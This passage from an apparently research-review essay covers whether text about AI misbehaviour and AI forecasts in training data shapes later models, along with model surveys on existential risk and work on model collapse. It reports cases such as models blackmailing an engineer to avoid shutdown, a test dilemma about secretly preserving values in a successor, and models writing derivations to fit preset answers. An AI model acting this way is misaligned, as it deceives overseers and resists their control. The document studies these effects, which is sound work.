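The researchers also planted their facts at the end of training, in models already trained to answer questions. A score page in a pretraining corpus comes earlier, and post-training could weaken or change what the model learned from it. Wang's team found that planted beliefs survived further training on mathematics, but did not try training that rewards cautious answers about the future.

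## An experiment on training with text about AI misbehaviour

Tice and colleagues added documents during pretraining, varying how the text described AI behaviour. They then gave every model the same post-training and tested which actions the models chose. Adding documents during pretraining is closer to what would happen to a web page in a corpus than planting facts in a finished model, but the experiment did not measure what the models believed.

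### The hypothesis

A pretrained model given a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" may respond the way AI characters in its training data usually do, and many of those characters lie to people or resist being switched off. A model could therefore become *misaligned*, acting against the intentions of its developers and users, partly because people have often written about AI doing so. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

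Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under the name TurnTrout (2025). Turner argued that a powerful model trained on a blog post about the probable bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. A disclaimer on Turner's post recommends changing how developers train AI rather than asking worried people to stop writing, and adds that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

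The early evidence was suggestive at best. Turner cited an analysis of which training texts had most influenced a model's stated wish to keep functioning, and these included a script with HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen replied in the comments that the next text on the list was about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories with no AI in them. Another commenter quoted Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's own experiments on AI deception. This shows that text about AI misbehaviour can turn up in a later model's output, but not that it made the model behave worse. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical".

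### What went into the training text

Tice's team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. These models are small by current standards, and each cost only about $35,000 to train, so the team could compare several. The team trained the standard version on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents and some multiple-choice questions.

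For the *filtered* version, the team used its broad keyword list to remove nearly all discussion of AI. The software dropped any document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "large language model", and any that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "dangerous". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. The removed text included a news report that mentioned a mine-detecting robot and an advertisement for a networking course in the middle of a podcast.

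The remaining versions included all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one set of documents, the AI takes the aligned action, often after considering the misaligned one, and in the other set it takes the misaligned action. Several language models wrote the documents in formats such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

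The team added the documents at three different points:

- **Throughout training:** 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining, about 1 percent of each.
- **In midtraining only:** 0.5 billion tokens, again about 1 percent of that stage.
- **At the very end:** 0.5 billion tokens in an extra run of 1 billion, so half of what the model saw there was synthetic.

### The choices in the test

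Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values.

The team took 2,671 of the questions from articles, podcasts and *AI 2027*, and had synthetic documents written to match them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents. The team asked every question in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time.

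The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training and after it, the latter without any extra instructions about being a helpful assistant.

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
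| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned AI, at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Including documents about aligned AI throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, measured before post-training. On the textbook questions, misaligned choices fell from 40 to 6 percent, which shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. However, both sets of questions present similar dilemmas in the same format.

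Documents about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect when the team spread them throughout training. Misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on the article questions, roughly chance level, and did not rise on the textbook questions. Adding the same kind of document late in training had a large effect on both sets. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. The model trained on such documents from the start even became less misaligned early in midtraining, while its training data still included them.

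Only the comparison between the filtered and standard models tests the effect of text people had already put on the web, and the filtered model made fewer misaligned choices. This gives Turner's hypothesis some support, but the filter also removed neutral and technical writing about AI, so the result can't show that stories about dangerous machines were responsible. The standard model was also the most likely to choose an answer by its position. When scores are averaged over both answer orders, this tendency pulls them towards 50 percent, so part of the gap may come from how the standard model handled the test format.

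Removing text about AI helped less than adding documents about good conduct, and the team found little reason to do both. Before post-training, the model trained with the added documents throughout made misaligned choices 4 percent of the time when text about AI was filtered out, and 9 percent when it was not. After post-training, this difference had largely disappeared.

In a separate comparison, the team used public-domain fiction rewritten to include good AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories were mostly plot and scenery, and that the dilemma documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test.

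### After post-training

Post-training consisted of 2.15 million sample conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It narrowed most of the differences without removing them. On the article questions, the gap between the standard model and the one trained with aligned documents throughout fell from 36 percentage points to 22. The gap between the standard and filtered models fell from 14 points to 4, though it was about 10 when the prompt described the models as AI assistants.

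In the strangest result, the model that had seen documents about misaligned AI throughout training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the standard model, 27 percent against 35. One possible reason is that a model that has learned clearly what bad conduct is can be trained out of it more easily. When the documents came late in training, however, the model was worse than the standard one even after post-training. The simple version of the hypothesis, that more text about bad AI produces worse AI, therefore fits only some of these models.

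The remaining differences were fairly durable. After post-training, the team trained the models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and the models' scores changed little. But documents about aligned AI did not protect against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave generally. All the main versions did so after training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

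Adding aligned documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of ability, from 49 percent to 45 when the documents were included throughout training and to 47 when they were added late. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66 percent to 55 when they were included throughout. Tice's team could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

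Other models in the paper can be compared with the post-trained versions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which was not trained on these documents, made misaligned choices on 15 percent of the article questions, nearly as few as the best versions in the experiment. GPT-5.2 made them on less than 1 percent when the prompt asked it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Training on documents about aligned AI is evidently one way to get a low score on this test, but it isn't necessary.

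### The objection from post-training

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published before the experiment, the AI Futures Project argues that pretraining is only a "minority influence" on a model's values. The group, which wrote *AI 2027*, was answering critics who feared that such scenarios could cause what they describe. Its main example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like a robot from a film. Like its developer, Claude also shows more concern for animal welfare than most people who write on the internet.

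The group expects post-training to matter even more as developers devote more computing power to it. It cites a projection that training on reasoning tasks would grow from 1–10 percent of the total to half by 2026. But it says it knows of no formal argument that a stage's share of computing power equals its share of influence on values.

It also discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which training on documents about Claude cheating on tasks made Claude more likely to cheat. Even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. The group adds that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of training text. If such text proved harmful, they say, developers could filter it out or add a million stories about good AI.

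The results from Tice's team count against the strongest form of this view, because models given identical post-training still had very different scores. However, the post-training was fairly weak for this purpose. Its safety examples dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. It also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily.

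### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents with a more demanding kind of post-training. Researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then learned to solve problems in mathematics, programming and question answering through reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

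On the multiple-choice questions from Tice's team, the versions ranked in the expected order but with smaller gaps, and the gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. In tests based on chats, the versions trained with either set of documents usually behaved as well as the version without them, or better. On one benchmark about human well-being, the version with documents about *misaligned* AI did best. In tests where the model worked as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly.

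OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model. The amount of training text may also have been too small, and its effects might have lasted better if it had been used earlier in training. Even so, this experiment is the best evidence for the AI Futures Project's position, because a change that looked large on questions similar to the documents mostly disappeared in more realistic situations.

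Anthropic's research on blackmail suggests the opposite. In a fictional scenario, models from several companies threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover the situation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model worked as an agent with access to email, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

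Part of the evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained models on stories about admirable AI characters and on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In other runs, models trained on such documents kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning.

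Anthropic went further in a post on X, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), writing that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) described this as Claude fulfilling the predictions in the stories. The published experiments don't establish that. They show that adding good examples helps, but nobody removed the bad ones to see whether the blackmail stopped. The model could also have learned blackmail from stories about people, or recognised that the emails mentioned an affair for a reason.

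The same research also contains strong evidence that post-training is effective. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour in a set of similar scenarios from 22 percent to about 1 percent. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about how wide a range of situations post-training covers than about which stage is stronger. Post-training can override a great deal of pretraining in situations it covers well, but elsewhere the model has little besides pretraining to rely on.

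### Implications for forecast pages

Text written by language models, making up about 1 percent of the pretraining data, changed how another model behaved after post-training. This is the most useful result for the feedback loop, and it is evidence for the learning step under more realistic conditions than the experiments with planted facts. But Tice's team did not test dates, exposure scores or beliefs about AI progress, and a model can choose safe actions while giving poor forecasts.

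Some forecast pages resemble the text in the experiment. A page about the chance that AI will destroy humanity usually also describes how an AI might deceive or overpower people, so it could affect a model's conduct as well as its stated beliefs. *AI 2027* is itself a forecast with specific dates. A score page for actuaries doesn't describe such behaviour, and these results don't suggest that it would make a model more deceptive.

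The dispute about post-training may also have a different answer for forecasts, because the AI Futures Project's argument is about values. Developers work hard to keep a model from deceiving its users, but probably put much less work into how it answers questions about the future of actuaries. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught Claude facts about its constitution better than chats with the same content did. If that holds more generally, pretraining could influence a model's forecasts more than its conduct.

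The largest obstacle to applying the result is the amount of text used, which the researchers chose. It made up 1 percent of the corpus, over 3,000 times the share of the 100 imaginary score sites in the earlier example. Each test scenario had about 2,800 documents in each direction, or some 2 million tokens, compared with 50,000 tokens for each occupation on those sites.

The amount of synthetic text looks less extreme as a share of the text about AI. The filter flagged about 46 billion tokens of pretraining text as related to AI, a very broad subject, so the 5 billion synthetic tokens made up roughly a tenth of the text on that subject. They still affected the results of this test more than the other text did, perhaps because they dealt directly with the situations in the questions and, unlike score pages, did not contradict one another. The experiment can't show whether a model responds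 to the number of documents, their share of the corpus or their share of the topic, because the team never varied these separately.

Tice and colleagues released their models, so anyone could ask the standard and filtered versions when AI will reach some ability and compare the answers. But the filtered model might answer differently just because it learned so little about AI. A better test would add pages to the pretraining data of two models, with the pages identical except that one set gives 2030 as the date and the other gives 2050. The test would be repeated with different amounts of added text.

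## What 241 models say about existential risk from AI

Nobody has published such a test for forecasts. However, Julian Kauk's survey *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) records the stated beliefs of 241 finished models from 33 developers about one widely discussed forecast, the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked the models how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question was taken word for word from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range that it was 90 percent confident contained the true value, the cause it considered most likely out of four, and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting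 it offers. The models had no web access.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models agree, because each model's estimate is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of just under 6 points for single answers from the models, still about a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

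Estimates varied less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released later. The average estimate did not change significantly with release date. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, produced higher estimates of the risk. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 percent for those priced at $16. The cause given in 88 percent of answers was loss of control over AI.

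### Why the models might agree

The models may all have learned from the same human sources. Kauk found words such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher" in 18 percent of the explanations. Similarly, a reasoning transcript in *Value Leakage* (2026) shows a model estimating the chance of human-level AI before 2035 by recalling prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus.

But a model that repeated the survey's median would answer 5 percent. The 10 percent may come from another way of reporting the same survey. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), for example, repeats the survey's finding that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A model trained on many repetitions of this statement could associate "10 percent" with the question, even though half of the researchers who answered Kauk's version gave 5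 percent or less.

Machine-written text could have the same effect. Visokay's team estimates that its share of the web roughly doubled between January 2025 and August 2026. Models' answers converged over much the same period, which is consistent with such an effect, but Kauk has no data on what any model was trained on. A model that mentions expert surveys could have learned about them from a person's article or from another model's summary. Kauk has added to the machine-written text online by publishing the models' raw answers. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped write the paper, which has the 10 percent figure in its title.

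Similar post-training may also explain why the estimates are so close. Developers may reward measured answers to contested questions, and 10 percent sounds serious without sounding alarmist. Newer models gave more similar estimates and higher upper bounds, as one would expect if developers were teaching models to express more uncertainty. However, models from companies in different countries gave almost the same number. Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the overall difference between regions was not statistically significant.

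Finally, the models might each have estimated the risk independently. Kauk considers this unlikely but says more capable models may have more information about their own abilities, which would fit the higher estimates from expensive models. However, larger models can also memorize more of what people have written. The strongest evidence against independent judgment is that longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates. It mainly raised the upper bound, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium. If the models were deriving their estimates, longer reasoning should sometimes have produced different ones.

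### Asking models to ignore published estimates

Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, an informal poll run by a company that sells access to AI models, required 50 models to build a mathematical model of catastrophic risk from first principles, without using anyone else's estimate. The median was 21 percent, and individual answers included 1, 4, 27 and 64 percent. The median is higher than Kauk's, which is no surprise because the question covered more kinds of catastrophe. The wide spread suggests that the models don't share a calculation that leads to 10 percent.

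Some of the calculations don't even support the answers given. GPT-5.5 pro reported a risk of 1 percent over 30 years. It assumed a starting level of computing power of 10<sup>6</sup> units that grows by 30 percent a year, a hazard of 10<sup>−9</sup> per unit, a 5 percent chance that alignment fails and a 20 percent chance that such a failure is catastrophic. Its own formula with these inputs gives

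$$1-\exp\left(-10^{-9}\times 10^{6}\times 0.05\times 0.20\times\frac{e^{0.30\times 30}-1}{0.30}\right)\approx 24\%$$

Grok 4 multiplied its factors to get 7.8 percent, then reported 12 percent after adding what it called a small term for unexpected events. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6 percent and reported 7 percent. These models may have started with a plausible number and written a derivation to fit it.

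The wording of the question also matters. DeepSeek V3.2 gave 64 percent in the first-principles poll, but 10–20 percent in another Opper poll on catastrophic risk. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asked five models to choose a range for the risk from *superintelligent* AI. Three chose 26–50 percent and two chose 1–10 percent. Kauk used a single English prompt, so the 10 percent may partly reflect its wording.

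### A test that could separate the explanations

Kauk's survey can't separate these explanations because all of them predict agreement, and newer models differ from older ones in several ways at once. Their training data probably contains more published estimates and more machine-written text, their developers may use more similar post-training, and they are more capable. The agreement between newer models on occupational exposure scores is hard to interpret for the same reason.

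Kauk suggests testing whether the models' stated risks persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. Researchers could train several models on a normal corpus and several on a copy without any passage that gives a probability of AI catastrophe. The copy would have to keep the arguments about AI risk, unlike the filtered corpus that Tice's team used.

If the models trained without the estimates still agreed on about 10 percent, published numbers would not be needed to explain the agreement. If their answers varied widely, those numbers would probably be the main source of the agreement. To learn whether human or machine-written estimates mattered more, researchers would also need a third corpus that kept only the estimates written by people. Asking all the models before and after post-training would show how much that stage contributed.

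### When models expect human-level AI

The models' answers differ much more on dates. In another round of Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, 50 models forecast when three levels of AI would arrive. "Weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI) would pass a five-minute Turing test and a university exam, and finish video games it had never seen. AGI would also match people at programming and physical work. Superintelligence would exceed people at nearly everything. The table gives the midpoint where a model's answer was a range.

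| Model | Weak AGI | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2031 | 2042 | 2061 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2035 | 2052 | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2028 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Opper's summary of the poll | 2028 | 2038 | 2050 |

Older models tend to give later dates for AGI, although GPT-OSS 120B gives a date ten years later than the older GPT-4.1 does. Older models may give later dates because they learned from older human forecasts. *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 paper in which AI researchers put a 50 percent chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the later survey that Kauk used, the corresponding date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047.

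In 2024, Davide's team asked 16 models how likely AGI was by the end of 2030. The answers ranged from 3 to 47.6 percent, with a median of 12.5 percent. The researchers say the median closely matches an expert forecast of 10 percent, but that forecast was for 2027. The experts would presumably have given a higher figure for 2030, so the typical model's estimate may have been lower than theirs.

### How accurate models are about progress

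Models seem to underestimate progress in several experiments, but part of the result comes from how the researchers measured it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances in eight disciplines. The models did about as well as chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. When asked for a date, they guessed too late on average, by 4.9 months for Llama 3.3 and 35.9 months for GPT-4o.

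However, the date questions covered only advances that had already happened by March 2026. A good forecaster who didn't know this would allow for some of them taking many more years, and so would also guess late on average. Llama 3.3 had the smallest average error even though its training data ended earlier than most other models' did, so outdated training data doesn't fully explain the errors either.

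In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82 percent of the changes and accounting for 49 percent of the variation in the size of their effects. All five models underestimated large effects. On average, Opus 5.5's predictions grew by only 0.61 units for each unit of actual effect.

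A forecaster with incomplete information should make moderate predictions, so this is not necessarily a bias. If the best available information accounts for 49 percent of the variation, ideal predictions grow by 0.49 units for each unit of actual change. By this standard, the predictions of Opus 5.5 and the other four models were slightly too bold. Bansal and colleagues asked for some changes that would make the programs better and others that would make them worse, so the result is not evidence of pessimism about AI progress.

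Models can also be too favourable to AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models overestimate the salaries of AI jobs more than those of similar jobs in other fields. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent. A model could therefore overstate AI's importance in the economy while having an outdated picture of what AI can do.

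### What year a model assumes it is

A model's picture of the present comes mostly from text that ends months or years before anyone uses the model. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models sentence openings such as "In 2022 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implicit current year. In 13 models that had not been post-trained, this was on average within ten months of the end of the training data.

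Telling a model the date does not correct this. When van Adrichem's team put a different year in the prompt, the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6 percent of cases, but the implicit year matched it in only 1.7 percent. A model that correctly gives the date as December 2026 might therefore still describe the AI systems of 2025 as current. This is an inference, because the experiment tested verb tenses rather than knowledge of AI.

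Models often make mistakes about their own training data too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates models state with their developers' dates and with estimates from tests of their knowledge. Grok 4 gave October 2023 as its cutoff, more than a year before the developer's date of November 2024. DeepSeek V3.1 and Amazon's Nova Pro also answered October 2023, the date Wu and colleagues list for GPT-4o. These models may have learned the date from text by or about GPT-4o, which would be a small example of one model repeating another's output. They could also have arrived at it separately, since the web has relatively little text about the last few months before a model's cutoff.

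### How quickly a page about AI goes out of date

Old information matters more in a field that changes quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks. If a page describes the state of AI a year ago, the current time horizon is longer than the one on the page by a factor of

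$$2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$$

The factor is about 3 for a page six months out of date, and about 100 for a page two years out of date if the same rate held throughout.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), forum user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every set of assumptions. If the newer doubling time is equally reliable, the horizons grow by a factor of between about 8 and 13 in one year. By contrast, a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

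A tenfold longer time horizon also does not make a model ten times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Experts' forecasts can look outdated just as quickly. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the longest METR had measured was about 5 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but the January forecast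 now looks more accurate than it did in March.

A model that learned an old growth rate can be further off than one that learned only an old starting point. Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours in January 2026 and a model forecasts when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes about five doublings. If the model assumes a doubling every 3.6 months, its forecast is mid-2027. If it assumes a doubling every seven months, close to the rate before 2026, its forecast is the end of 2028, about a year and a half later. If it used the right growth rate but mistook a year-old horizon for the current one, its forecast would be only one year late.

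Publishing such a forecast gives it a new date but doesn't update the information in it. A crawler that collects the page in December 2026 will record it as recent, even if its description of AI comes from training data that ended in 2024.

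## What repeated training on model output does to beliefs

For several years, researchers have trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before. They have mostly done this to see whether the models' writing gets worse, and have rarely looked at the models' beliefs.

### How rare cases disappear

Repeated training on model output can cause damage usually called *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, in which models lose information about rare cases, and a late stage, in which their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

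The main cause is sampling. Suppose one article in 1,000 puts the risk from AI at 90 percent, and a perfect model writes 1,000 new articles in which each view is as likely as before. The chance that none of them gives 90 percent is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

If a rare forecast figure happens to appear in none of 1,000 new articles, and the next model learns only from those articles, the figure is lost for good. If it appears in two, the next model will learn a rate of two in 1,000. Sampling errors compound because each model learns from its predecessor's output, including the chance errors. If the chain continues for long enough, every article will give the same figure.

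Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent their training data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. To see the combined effect, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, and these continuations became the next model's training data. Over nine generations, the models' perplexity on real articles, a measure of how badly they predict the text, rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colours.

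The team generated the text with beam search, which looks for probable continuations and so discards unusual ones faster than random sampling would. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping all earlier training data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. In one set of chains, the new stories replaced the old ones as training data for the next model. In the other, the new stories were added to the old ones. Replacement made the models worse with every round, while accumulation kept their error steady or reduced it. TinyStories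 was itself written by GPT models, so the experiment concerns keeping the original data and doesn't show that human text is special.

Accumulation also gives later models more training data. To check whether the extra data explained the result, the researchers ran chains in which each model trained on an equally large collection written entirely by the previous model. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

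For a simple linear model, the effect has an exact formula. If $E_1$ is the expected squared error of the first model, the error of model $n$ is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1 \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E_1$$

When each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds its full error to the errors before it. If the data accumulates instead, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training data, so its noise shrinks by a factor of $i$ and its contribution to the squared error by a factor of $i^2$. The total squared error therefore never exceeds the first model's by more than about two thirds.

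Accumulation doesn't fully solve the problem. In a similar test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

### Which kind of chain resembles the web

In *Position*, a review of 28 papers on model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the replacement experiments have little to do with how developers train models. On the internet, synthetic pages and new human ones are added to older pages instead of replacing them, and developers train on a selection from the whole collection. In experiments with this arrangement, the error seems to stabilise, though there was no proof of this at the time of the review.

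They also estimated that, in the simplest mathematical version of collapse, a corpus as large as the web would take trillions of training rounds to lose all variety, because the number of rounds grows with the amount of data. Rare material disappears much sooner. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time until a word disappears from a chain of models is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. If views behave like words, the findings of a single careful study of AI's effect on actuaries would be among the first to disappear.

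The theory is less settled than the review suggests. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a chain of models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain assumptions. It also constructs cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, finds that collapse generally persists with mixed data unless the synthetic share approaches zero.

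Much of this dispute is about how to define collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature, and a chain whose error rises by half and then stays there has collapsed under some but not others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) takes a sensible middle course, defining collapse as an error significantly larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. The factors that matter are clearer, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists them as the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains, and how the amount of training data changes over time.

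Most of these chains also contain a single line of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones, whereas the web mixes the output of many lines. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that there is little work on the long-term effects of training on such a mix. The title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that variety could help, but there is not much variety on existential risk, since the 241 models in Kauk's survey gave such similar answers.

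### How a belief can drift while the text stays good

For forecasts, drift away from the true average is a more serious concern than the loss of fluent English. Schaeffer and colleagues show why with an example from Shumailov's team, in which a program fits a bell curve to some numbers, draws new numbers from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The curve narrows until it has no width, and its centre drifts away from the true average. Shumailov's paper had emphasised the disappearance of rare cases, but the error grows without limit because the centre drifts.

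The number users see in a forecast is its central estimate. A model could write well and do well on every benchmark, yet give a date that differs by five years from the one a model three generations earlier learned from human writing.

The formula for accumulation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that errors are random. Random errors partly cancel, so the formula adds their squares, and that sum stays finite. A bias shared by all the models doesn't cancel, so the errors add up as $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which grows without limit, though very slowly.

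### Biases followed over generations

Two experiments come closer to tracking a belief. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations, adding new synthetic and human text to a growing pool at each generation. Each generation started from one of four small pretrained models, picked at random.

With a collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew until the synthetic share reached half, then levelled off. The pattern differed for other collections, and with Wikipedia text the largest drops came at intermediate shares.

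The researchers also measured political lean, using tweets by US senators in five mixtures, from all left-wing to all right-wing. Neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. Chains that began with a strong lean in either direction became more moderate, but those that began moderately left moved further left, and those that began moderately right ended up left of centre. The chains seem to have drifted towards a point slightly left of centre, presumably the lean of the pretrained models. Forecasts about AI might drift in the same way towards whatever number models already tend to produce, whether they start above or below it.

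In another test, Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together. They found 21 statistically significant links between features of the human text and later losses, 18 of them within a single domain. Reddit posts had little effect on what happened to generated Wikipedia paragraphs. If topics are as separate as these domains, the share of machine-generated text on a topic matters more than the average share across the web.

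Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied occupational bias, which is closer to the subject of score pages. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, had it write new ones, and repeated this for five rounds. They compared how well each model recognised the professions of men and of women. In the main chain, an index of the difference rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The bias already in the data grew stronger, with nurses more strongly associated with women and professors with men.

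Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear, but their figures support this only in part. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which had become more predictable. The same models fell from 42 to 32 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the decline was visible on a standard test. In a variant where the model saw three sample biographies and wrote new ones from scratch, the bias index rose to 18.8 by the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. When every round started again from an earlier model, the index rose to about 18 or 19 but fluctuated widely along the way. Repeated training strengthened the bias in most of the chains, but not steadily.

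### A simple model of the loop

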